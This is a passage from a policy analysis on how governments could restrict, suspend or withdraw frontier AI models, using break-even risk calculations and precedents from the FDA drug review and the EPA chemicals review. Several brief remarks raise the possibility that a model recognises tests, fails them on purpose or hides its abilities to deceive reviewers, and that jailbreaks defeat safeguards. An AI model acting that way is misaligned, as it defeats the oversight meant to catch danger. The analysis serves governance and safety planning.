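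A developer can also prohibit high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed allowing their strongest future models to be used only for purposes such as business, science and mathematics, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), citing Axios. To enforce such a limit, a developer has to know its customers and monitor what they do. OpenAI said in November that it monitors its models across "most" internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), so a reviewer should ask which uses it does not monitor.

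Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to deleting it. Deletion would rarely be sensible, because it would destroy evidence and rule out a return. In any shutdown, customers need a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on the fallback with safety-critical customers in advance and write it into their contracts. Redirecting requests from one model to another is already routine. Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically to a newer model from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). In an emergency, a developer could use the same method to move customers to an older model.

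All five measures require the developer to control access, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models. The measures mostly concern customers' use, but developers have begun to limit their own use of new models too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such limits reduce a risk from internal use that closing a public service would not.

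### A break-even calculation with invented figures

Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its users $2 billion a month. The government fears an attack that would kill a million people. It values each life at $10 million, so the attack would cost $10 trillion. Withdrawal is worthwhile if it reduces the monthly probability of the attack by more than

$2 billion / $10 trillion = 1 in 5,000.

If substitutes preserve 80% of the risk, however, withdrawal removes only a fifth of it, and the model itself must carry a monthly risk of at least 1 in 1,000. In general, withdrawal pays if

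*p* > *L* / [*K* × (1 − *s*)]

where *p* is the monthly probability that the model contributes to the catastrophe, *L* is the users' monthly loss, *K* is the cost of the catastrophe and *s* is again the share that substitutes preserve.

Suppose a restriction would remove half as much risk as withdrawal for a tenth of the cost. It would remove 10% of the model's risk for $200 million a month, which is worthwhile if the model's monthly risk is at least 1 in 5,000. Going on to full withdrawal would remove another 10% for another $1.8 billion a month, which is worthwhile only if the monthly risk is above about 1 in 560.

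The government should therefore leave the model alone if its monthly risk is below 1 in 5,000, restrict it if the risk is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 560, and withdraw it if the risk is higher. Comparing withdrawal only with doing nothing would give the wrong answer for some models. At a monthly risk of 1 in 800, for example, withdrawal has a net benefit of $500 million a month, but restriction has a net benefit of $1.05 billion a month.

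These are high probabilities for such a terrible event. A monthly risk of 1 in 560 comes to about 2% a year.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The restriction always costs a tenth as much as withdrawal.

| Change to the example | Restriction pays above | Withdrawal beats restriction above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 560 |
| Withdrawal costs users $10 billion a month | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
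| The catastrophe kills 10 million people | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Substitutes preserve 50% of the risk | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Substitutes preserve 98% of the risk | 1 in 500 | 1 in 56 |
| Restriction removes 90% as much risk as withdrawal | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 110 |
| Restriction removes 20% as much risk as withdrawal | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 890 |

The size of the catastrophe and the share that substitutes preserve matter most, because both are poorly known and either can change the answer tenfold. The users' loss is easier to estimate. For American consumers, the rough estimates given earlier range from $0.75 billion to $3 billion a month, depending on how many models a government withdraws.

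How well the restriction works mainly affects the choice between restriction and withdrawal. Testers can measure this input most directly, by attacking the restricted service, so a government should usually pay for that test before it withdraws a model. On these assumptions, a restriction is the best choice at some level of risk only if the share of withdrawal's risk reduction it achieves is larger than the share of withdrawal's loss it causes. A restriction that removed half as much risk as withdrawal and caused half the loss would never be better than both withdrawing the model and leaving it unrestricted.

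The example leaves out smaller and more common harms. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate such harms from cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. For a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview, they estimate $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. They stress that their inputs are illustrative guesses.

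Their total comes to about $5.7 billion a month. If 80% of that harm still occurred through substitutes, withdrawal would prevent $1.1 billion of it, less than the $2 billion it cost in the example. The restriction would prevent nearly $570 million of harm at a cost of $200 million. But the estimate leaves out what defenders gain from AI, and about 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders may gain most. If better defences offset three-quarters of the harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion a year, or about $2.6 billion a month, and the restriction's benefit would only slightly exceed its cost. On these figures, the harm from ordinary cybercrime supports restricting a model but does not by itself support withdrawing it.

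### What the calculation cannot settle

Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe well. Past incidents give little data, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out how hard it is to anticipate all the plausible routes to extreme harm. But decision-makers can use the break-even figure to see how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify withdrawal. If every serious estimate is well below 1 in 5,000, they can keep the model deployed without agreeing on an exact probability.

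The estimates will often fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose nine experts put the monthly risk at 1 in a million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely because of the tenth expert. A government would learn more by examining that expert's reasons than by averaging the answers. It could also ask the experts about each step of an attack separately, which makes disagreements easier to find. Anterola and colleagues tried this for biological weapons, which could plausibly kill a million people, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a numerical limit.

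Extinction is even harder to price. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts its cost at $487 trillion to $600 trillion. The lower figure is the world's total wealth, and the higher one comes from Richard Posner, an American judge, who valued each life at only $50,000. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people would be worth $80,000 trillion. If 80% of the risk remained because users switched to substitutes, withdrawal would be worth its cost at a monthly extinction risk of about 1 in 50,000 or higher, assuming extinction cost $500 trillion. At $80,000 trillion, that threshold would fall to 1 in 8 million.

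Posner used his price to judge a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, he put the research benefit at $2.1 billion and the collider's cost at $1.7 billion, for a net gain of $400 million. He put the chance of catastrophe over ten years at one in a million. With extinction priced at $500 trillion after discounting, the expected loss was $500 million, so the collider was not worth running. The article also runs the calculation at $35,000 per life, which it describes as just as arbitrary. With the same discount, the expected loss falls to $350 million, and the collider becomes worthwhile.

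Economists can avoid putting a price on a life by asking how much risk people would accept in return for the benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 0.28% in return for transformative AI. A single deployed model offers much smaller benefits, so its acceptable risk should be much lower.

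Withdrawing a model can be justified even though users are certain to lose it and the catastrophe will probably never happen. That difference is a reason to estimate the chance of catastrophe carefully, but a small chance of an enormous loss can justify accepting a smaller loss that is certain, as it does when people insure a house. Governments can also compensate users who lose a model, which they cannot do for people killed in a catastrophe.

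The calculation also treats each month alike and leaves out what a government might learn. Suppose officials think the monthly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 200, high enough to justify withdrawal. But if a one-month review could establish which figure is right, they should suspend the model until the result is known. Compared with a one-year withdrawal, this would save users $22 billion if the risk proved low, without reducing protection if it proved high.

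The best argument for suspending a model is that a government can lift the suspension later, while a catastrophe can't be undone. Suspension is less useful if no available test could show whether the model is dangerous enough to withdraw, and lifting it doesn't give users back the work they lost.

### Fixed limits on acceptable risk

Many industries set a maximum acceptable risk in advance. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI should have such limits too.

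The best argument for such a limit is that people commit to it before they know which product it will affect. A developer with a finished model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable. The same limit can also apply to different dangers, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while tolerating a greater biological risk. And if a regulator sets the limit, the public has some say in the risks it bears.

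*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers' own policies mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on probability and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave what appears to be OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in fully numerical terms.

Industrial limits can be extremely strict when applied to AI. The Dutch nuclear industry lowers the acceptable probability a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to a million deaths, its formula allows a risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. The break-even point for withdrawal in the example was 1 in 1,000 a month, more than ten trillion times higher. The Dutch rule was not designed for accidents of that size. Nobody could show that a deployed model met it, so a government that adopted it would in effect withdraw every frontier model.

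A more lenient limit can still conflict with the break-even calculation. Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion in extra cyber harm a year, a figure that Californian law applies to a single incident. To stay below it, a restricted service would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. The restriction in the example would fall far short of that, although it was worth far more than it cost. The benchmark excludes benefits, and users would lose twice its annual limit in one month of withdrawal.

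A limit also depends on the same uncertain estimates as the break-even calculation, and it gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want limits to inform decisions without determining them. They suggest using limits mainly to set capability thresholds, because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk.

They also describe a common arrangement that combines a limit with a comparison of costs. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Between that limit and a lower one, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean more than three times the benefit, it would require the restriction in the example once the monthly risk reached 1 in 15,000, and withdrawal once it reached about 1 in 1,700. This seems the best use of a limit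 here, because it leans towards safety while still counting what users lose.

### The best case for precaution

Precautionary reasoning starts from the possibility that the risk estimates are badly wrong. If analysts overlook a route to catastrophe, their total will be too low, and nobody can learn from an accident that ends civilisation. The people at risk include many who never used the model or agreed to its release. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues for extremely strict limits on catastrophic risks from scientific experiments. It accepts that caution might delay or rule out some interesting experiments, but denies that every interesting experiment must go ahead.

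This reasoning is weaker for a deployed model than for an experiment nobody has run. Cancelling an experiment leaves the world as it was, whereas withdrawing a model takes a tool away from hospitals and security teams while attackers may keep a substitute. Withdrawal could also lead to a disaster nobody foresaw. Precaution supports withdrawal most strongly when a model can do something no other available model can, its safeguards have failed, and few defenders depend on it.

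Precaution supports suspension more strongly when a credible report suggests that a catastrophe is possible and a short review could check it. A government should not need a reliable probability before it acts in such a case. Koessler and colleagues similarly favour a larger margin of safety where the harm would be greater and harder to reverse. Without a deadline, though, officials could use the same uncertainty to justify keeping the model offline forever.

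### Findings that would justify each measure

A restriction is the right first response when the danger comes from particular users, features or uses. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at a fixed computing budget. Their rule applies when the lower end of a statistical interval for the success rate is above zero. With the interval they chose, a single success is always enough, so more attempts make a model more likely to trigger the rule. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both passed this threshold in April 2026, so the rule would probably cover all the latest flagships and could not be used to decide which of them to withdraw.

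Moving from restriction to suspension requires evidence that the restriction is failing and that serious harm is likely before a repair. That evidence could be a jailbreak that reliably unlocks an ability no rival offers, or the discovery that filters are off for an unknown number of users. A serious attack by a customer's agent could also justify suspension if the developer could not explain it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a trigger for biology that doesn't require a real weapon. If someone used a model to design a harmless organism by the same methods a dangerous one would require, the developer would hold an emergency meeting, then limit the model to safety-critical users and move everyone else to the previous model until it had fixed the problem.

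Suspension should become withdrawal if the developer's repair has not passed an independent test by the deadline, or if nobody can separate the dangerous ability from the model's ordinary uses. Even then, withdrawal must remove enough additional risk to justify the additional loss. Whether it does depends partly on which rival models remain available.

A developer or government should write down such findings in advance. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that, in a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected a halt to AI development but said the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has kept that promise unless it names the evidence that would change its mind.

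### How mistakes would show afterwards

| Measure | Signs that a stronger measure was needed | Signs that it did too much |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Attackers still obtain the blocked ability, or agents still exceed their instructions | Most blocked requests turn out to be harmless, and defenders lose useful work |
| Suspension | The same failure recurs soon after the model returns | Tests within days show that weaker models could do the same |
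| Withdrawal | Harm continues through the developer's own use or comparable models left in service | Misuse moves to other models at once, while defenders fall behind on repairs |

People notice excessive measures quickly, because users complain and companies publish their losses, but there may be no sign that a measure is too weak until a catastrophe happens. Even a year without a catastrophe may provide little evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a government thinks a model's monthly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance that the higher figure is right falls only from 50% to 49.7%.

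A government needs evidence that accumulates quickly, such as failed attacks, successful jailbreaks and cases where a person stopped an agent just in time. Before choosing a measure, it should predict how often these will happen, then compare its predictions with the actual counts every few months. It should also check rival companies' records. If it withdraws one model and blocked requests for help with hacking rise sharply on the others, the attackers have probably moved to those models.

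## Choosing between a blanket rule and case-by-case review

A government can judge each above-cap model separately or adopt a blanket rule that withdraws or exempts them all. Officials can apply a blanket rule quickly, but it will be wrong for some models. Reviewers can avoid many of those mistakes if their tests are good and they finish while the models are still in use.

### The case for a blanket rule

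Once officials have a list of the models above the cap, they can apply a blanket rule on the day the cap takes effect. They don't need hearings or experts on biological weapons.

A blanket rule also gives developers less to lobby for. In a case-by-case review, each company has a reason to press the officials judging its model, and even a delay is worth money to it. A blanket rule removes those decisions about individual models. Companies can still lobby over the level of the cap, but states set it once for everyone.

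Rival states would find a blanket rule easier to verify than case-by-case review. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as objective, quantifiable and verifiable after training, so a rule based on it would not require either side to trust the other's opinion about what is dangerous. It also warns that there is no agreed standard for measuring compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data. States could avoid disagreements over measurement by listing the models by name. Inspectors would still have to find out which model a company was running, but they would not have to judge its safeguards.

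The best argument for withdrawing every model is that a blanket rule doesn't depend on tests. If a model can recognise a test or fail one on purpose, reviewers may clear it by mistake, but a blanket rule would take it offline anyway.

A blanket exemption would leave every dangerous model in service, but it is just as quick as a blanket withdrawal, as hard to lobby against and as easy to verify. Someone who wants a blanket rule for its speed or ease of verification therefore still needs another reason to choose withdrawal over exemption.

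### The case for reviewing each model

Reviewers can exempt models, such as GPT-4, that exceed the cap but pose little danger. They can also look below the cap for dangerous models that a blanket rule would miss, including small models distilled from large ones.

Reviewers can also set conditions, such as disabling long autonomous tasks, and revisit them when testers find a new jailbreak. A blanket rule could include conditions too, but the same ones would have to apply to a video generator and a hacking agent.

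### When a rule costs less than a standard

Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance how fast drivers may go. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a driver was reasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule generally costs more to write, since lawmakers have to investigate the subject first, while a standard costs more each time someone has to interpret or apply it. A rule is therefore usually cheaper when the same situation comes up often.

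Suppose a good rule for existing models would cost $200 million to research and write, plus $100,000 to apply to each model, while a separate review would cost $5 million per model. The rule would be cheaper if there were at least 41 models. For 30 models, the rule would cost $203 million and the reviews $150 million, compared with $206 million and $300 million for 60 models.

These figures are invented, but they show why the level of the cap matters. A low cap covers many more models than a high one, so individual reviews make more sense under a high cap. Administrative costs are small compared with the harm from a wrong decision, so they should determine the choice only when both methods are about equally accurate.

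Another reason to prefer rules, according to Kaplow, is that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. This advantage is smaller for existing models, because no rule can change how developers trained them. But a rule announced in advance can change what developers do before it takes effect. If developers expect states to exempt every existing model, they have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the deadline. Negotiators could remove that incentive by exempting only models that were in service when the talks began.

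Kaplow also separates whether lawmakers settle a law's content in advance from how detailed the law is. "Withdraw every model above 10²⁵ FLOP" is a very simple rule. A more detailed rule might require withdrawal if a model completes a named cyberattack test and independent testers defeat its safeguards within 40 hours. That rule would be more accurate and still leave officials little discretion, though developers might prepare their models for the named test without making them safer in general.

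### How often a review has to be right

Suppose 60 models are above the cap and three of them are dangerous. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of dangerous models and mistake 10% of safe ones for dangerous. The table gives the average result.

| Policy | Dangerous models withdrawn | Dangerous models left in service | Safe models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt all | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Review each | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
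| Withdraw all | 3 | 0 | 57 |

Withdrawing every model removes 0.6 more dangerous models and 51.3 more safe ones than review does. It is the better policy only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 85 times as bad as losing a safe one (51.3 / 0.6). If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous models, this threshold falls to about 34. Exempting every model is better than the original review only if missing a dangerous model is less than about 2.4 times as bad as losing a safe one (5.7 / 2.4). The original review is therefore the best policy over a wide range of ratios, from about 2.4 to 85.

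At a ratio of 85, using the figures in the earlier break-even example, blanket withdrawal would be the better policy only if each dangerous model had almost a 9% chance every month of enabling an attack that killed a million people. If withdrawing every model at once left attackers with no substitutes, the threshold would still be about 1.7% a month. Users would also have fewer substitutes, which would raise the threshold again.

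The result depends heavily on how many models are dangerous. If 15 of the 60 were dangerous, blanket withdrawal would be better at a ratio above 13.5. A government with good reason to think a quarter of its listed models are dangerous should therefore take blanket withdrawal much more seriously.

Delay weakens case-by-case review in much the same way as poor accuracy. Suppose people would use all 60 models for three more years, and the reviews take one year, during which every model stays available. Reviewers then prevent only two years of use of each dangerous model they catch. Blanket withdrawal is then the better policy when the ratio is above 38, even though the reviewers' tests are as accurate as before.

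Including models below the cap shifts the comparison toward case-by-case review. Suppose reviewers also examine 40 smaller models, two of which are dangerous. With the same error rates, they would withdraw a total of four dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. Blanket withdrawal would still remove three dangerous models and 57 safe ones, which is worse on both counts.

Case-by-case review has two problems that are easy to miss in the averages. First, reviewers in the original example withdraw 8.1 models on average, but only 2.4 of them are dangerous, because safe models are much more common. An independent second test would therefore be worthwhile before a suspension became a withdrawal. Second, the chance that reviewers miss all three dangerous models is less than 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if one trick defeats the tests for all three. Reviewers should therefore use different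 kinds of evidence, including records of real use, instead of repeating one type of test.

### The American review of 4,000 medicines

The closest precedent is the US government's review of medicines that were already on sale when the law became stricter. From 1938, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, Congress also required proof that drugs worked, even for those the FDA had already cleared. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of the drugs were still on the market. Companies were also selling thousands of similar drugs, known as "me-toos", without applications of their own.

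Congress chose case-by-case review over either blanket option. It treated the old drugs as approved and gave their makers two years to gather evidence, after which the FDA could withdraw any drug that lacked it. The Supreme Court held that the law's grandfather clause covered only drugs that had never been subject to the rules for new drugs.

The FDA did not have enough experts to review the drugs itself. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts each, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The panels reviewed drugs by class, using evidence that the companies submitted, and finished in three years. According to the Supreme Court, they examined about 16,500 claims, found 70% of them unsupported by substantial evidence, and judged only 434 drugs effective for every claimed use. The FDA puts the share of claims rated less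 than "effective" lower, at 40%, but agrees that only about one drug in eight was judged effective for every claimed use.

Acting on the findings took much longer. The FDA published its own conclusion on each drug and then gave the company more time to find evidence while the drug stayed on sale: 12 months if the drug was "probably effective", six if it was "possibly effective", and 30 days if substantial evidence was lacking. The American Public Health Association sued over the delays. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), Judge Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the FDA had expected to publish all its findings by July 1971 but still had 814 reports to evaluate in February 1972. It had also left drugs on the market after their makers missed the deadline to ask for a hearing. Bryant ruled that Congress had already allowed two years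 and that the agency could not keep extending that period, and he decided to set a deadline.

The following year, the Supreme Court removed another source of delay. It ruled that a company had to show that its drug worked, and that the FDA could refuse a hearing if the company offered no evidence of the required kind, which excluded doctors' impressions. The case concerned Hynson, which had defended Lutrexin, a drug used against premature labour, with references to published work, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. Hynson later sent more data, but the FDA refused it a hearing. A majority of the justices thought the company had submitted enough to deserve one, so Hynson won on that point.

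The U.S. Supreme Court also let the FDA settle the status of all similar drugs, known as "me-toos," in one proceeding, as long as every maker could take part. If the agency had to sue each company separately, the first one to lose would have to stop selling while its competitors continued. The Court wrote that "only paralysis would result" from relying on such lawsuits. In a related case, it held that me-toos were not exempt from the new requirement either.

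By 1984 the FDA had completed 98% of the review and had found about a third of the drugs ineffective. Of some 3,400 products, a blanket exemption would have left more than 1,100 ineffective ones on sale, and a blanket withdrawal would have removed more than 2,200 that worked. The review was more accurate than either blanket rule, but it took 18 years from the first panels to get that far, and the last cases took longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions from as late as April 2022 and six proceedings that remain open, and the drugs in those proceedings may stay on the market.

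An 18-year review would be too slow to be useful for AI models, since OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT after about six months. But the experts needed only three of the 18 years. Most of the delay came afterwards, from extensions, hearings and litigation, which a government can limit by law before a review begins.

### Why the chemicals review achieved so little

In 1976, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict industrial chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commercial use when the agency began its reviews in 1979. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reported that the EPA had required tests of only about 200 chemicals and had restricted only five existing ones.

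The main difference from the drug review was the burden of proof. Before the EPA could make a company test a chemical, it had to show that existing data were inadequate, and that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger to get the tests that would have provided that evidence. Each testing rule could take two to ten years.

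The EPA's hardest defeat was over asbestos, which causes lung cancer. The agency spent ten years on a rule to phase out nearly all products containing it, and in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the rule for lack of "substantial evidence". According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, the ruling led the EPA to give existing chemicals a lower priority. Drug law also requires "substantial evidence", but from the company that wants to keep its product on sale.

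The comparison isn't perfect, because the EPA had far more products to examine than the FDA did. But that doesn't explain why the EPA could not ban asbestos, which it had studied for a decade.

Congress rewrote the act in 2016 and set deadlines, but these helped less than expected. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 38 chemicals at some stage of evaluation or control, which is behind the new law's schedule. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency was falling further behind its deadlines in June 2026 and that its resources might be cut.

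### Who should have to prove what

A law on AI models should avoid the EPA's trap by separating the duty to provide evidence from the duty to prove a case. Every developer with a model above the cap should have to supply test results, incident records and access for outside testers, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous. As proposed earlier, the developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate only after the government had used that evidence to raise a specific concern.

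Researchers disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", with Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. Righetti also points out that tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. If a model can't answer hard questions about biology, it probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may still be of little practical help. He suggests that testers start from evidence that would persuade the public, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help, and work backwards to a practical test.

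A case-by-case review could begin with a short test of every model for dangerous abilities. Reviewers could clear any model that plainly lacked them, unless there were signs that it was hiding what it could do. Many older models would probably be cleared at this stage, and the rest would need a full examination of their safeguards.

The government should also publish what evidence it will accept. The FDA could refuse hearings because its regulations described an adequate trial in detail, including the choice of patients and the comparison group. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court noted that refusing hearings this way depends on precise regulations. The law has no comparable description of an adequate jailbreak test, so someone would have to write one before the reviews started.

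### Deadlines and use during the review

A deadline works better if missing it has consequences. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* reported that the EPA had missed a deadline that, if met, would have blocked states from regulating more than a dozen chemicals. States are now free to regulate them, which chemical companies had hoped to prevent, so the companies have a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

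When the review of an AI model misses a deadline, the consequence should depend on who is late. If the developer fails to submit its evidence on time, its permission to offer the model should lapse. If the reviewers are late, the model should stay available under temporary conditions, and the government should have to explain the delay publicly. Without this distinction, a developer could profit by stalling, or officials could withdraw a model by not finishing their work.

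The FDA's practice of leaving drugs on sale during review was easier to defend than the same practice would be for AI. An ineffective decongestant wastes money, and an ineffective drug for a serious illness can do real harm, but a dangerous model might contribute to a disaster before its review was finished. However, suspending every model until reviewers cleared it would amount to a blanket withdrawal lasting months or years.

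A reasonable compromise would bar the developer from weakening safeguards, giving the model more autonomy or opening its restricted abilities to new customers until the review ended. Officials would suspend a model only if serious harm was substantially likely in the meantime. They could also follow the FDA in giving companies less time when the evidence is worse. For example, a developer might have six months to answer a minor doubt about its monitoring, but 30 days if testers had repeatedly defeated its biology filters.

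### Whether there are enough reviewers

Suppose a full review takes six people four months. If the EU's 36-person evaluation unit did nothing else, it could complete 18 reviews a year, so 60 models would take more than three years. By then, developers would have retired many of them.

A government can shorten the queue by reviewing related models together. Versions with the same weights could share one set of ability tests and then have their safeguards checked separately. A version fine-tuned to remove refusals, or a small model distilled from a large one, resembles a me-too drug, which is a close variant of an existing drug, and a new name should not exempt it from review. The government should review the newest and most widely used models first, because a wrong decision about them would do the most harm.

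Borrowing experts would also help, as it helped the FDA. But the drug panels mostly read existing evidence, while AI reviewers would also have to run tests, and many people with the right skills work for the companies under review. States should therefore count their independent evaluators before they promise a date.

### How rival states could agree on the results

The United States and China might each suspect the other of clearing its own companies' models. A joint panel would reduce that suspicion, but its voting rule would strongly affect which models are withdrawn. In the example of 60 models, if each country runs its own review, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, requiring both to vote to withdraw a model removes 1.9 dangerous models and 0.6 safe ones on average. Letting either country withdraw a model alone removes 2.9 dangerous models and 10.8 safe ones. The second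 rule is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 11 times as bad as losing a safe one.

That calculation assumes honest reviewers. But if both governments had to agree to withdraw a model, each could protect its own companies, and if either could act alone, each could remove its rival's best products. States could limit such abuse by agreeing on the test and the passing score before anyone knew the results.

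Sharing access would be harder. A thorough review may require the model's weights, and neither government would want to give a rival the weights of a model that can break into hardened networks. Each country could instead test its own models while foreign inspectors watched, but the inspectors would have to trust that the model being tested was the one in service. A blanket rule has its clearest advantage here, because states that cannot agree on how to check test results may still be able to agree on a list of models to withdraw.

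### Mixed designs and who supports them

Most practical designs combine a rule with a review. The rule determines which models officials must examine and what happens to a model if nobody makes a decision, and the review allows exceptions.

| Design | What happens without a decision | Who must act to change that | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt all | Models stay | Nobody can, under the rule itself | The MIRI draft, in effect |
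| Continued use unless a test shows danger | Models stay | The government | Closest to Righetti's view of the burden of proof |
| Expiry unless the developer makes a safety case | Models go | The developer | Closest to Miotti and Wasil's view of that burden |
| Withdraw all | Models go | Nobody can, under the rule itself | The wording of Miotti and Wasil's treaty |

Other proposals fall between the extremes. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposals by Alaga and Schuett and by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would, like PauseAI's, make further development or deployment depend on evaluations. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist. These proposals are mainly about new models, so their supporters might accept a different arrangement for old ones.

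The less disruptive of the mixed designs keeps models in use unless a test shows danger, so the government has to intervene only where it finds a problem. But a dangerous model also stays in use if the government is slow or short of staff, or if the model deceives it by hiding its abilities.

Each model's permission would end on a fixed date unless independent reviewers had accepted the developer's safety case, so the developer would have a reason to hurry. The EU's chemicals law uses a similar method for substances of very high concern. Stephenson explains that a manufacturer must show either that it can adequately control the risks of a use, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. The law also places the burden on companies in other ways, and the EU gave itself 11 years to phase it in.

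Case-by-case review becomes a blanket rule for most models if a government has too few reviewers. If they finish only 18 of 60 reviews in the first year, the other 42 models will all stay deployed or all be withdrawn, depending on whether the law lets models operate while they await review. This happens whether or not the models are dangerous.

The law could set different defaults for different models. Permission would expire for a model that had reached a level of dangerous ability set in the law, unless its developer made a safety case about that danger. GPT-6 Astra's developer, for example, would have to show that its safeguards against cyberattacks worked. A model above the cap that had not reached such a level would stay in service unless a test or an incident gave officials a reason to examine it. The law could stagger the expiry dates so that the most capable models came first and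 no more permissions expired in a year than reviewers could handle.
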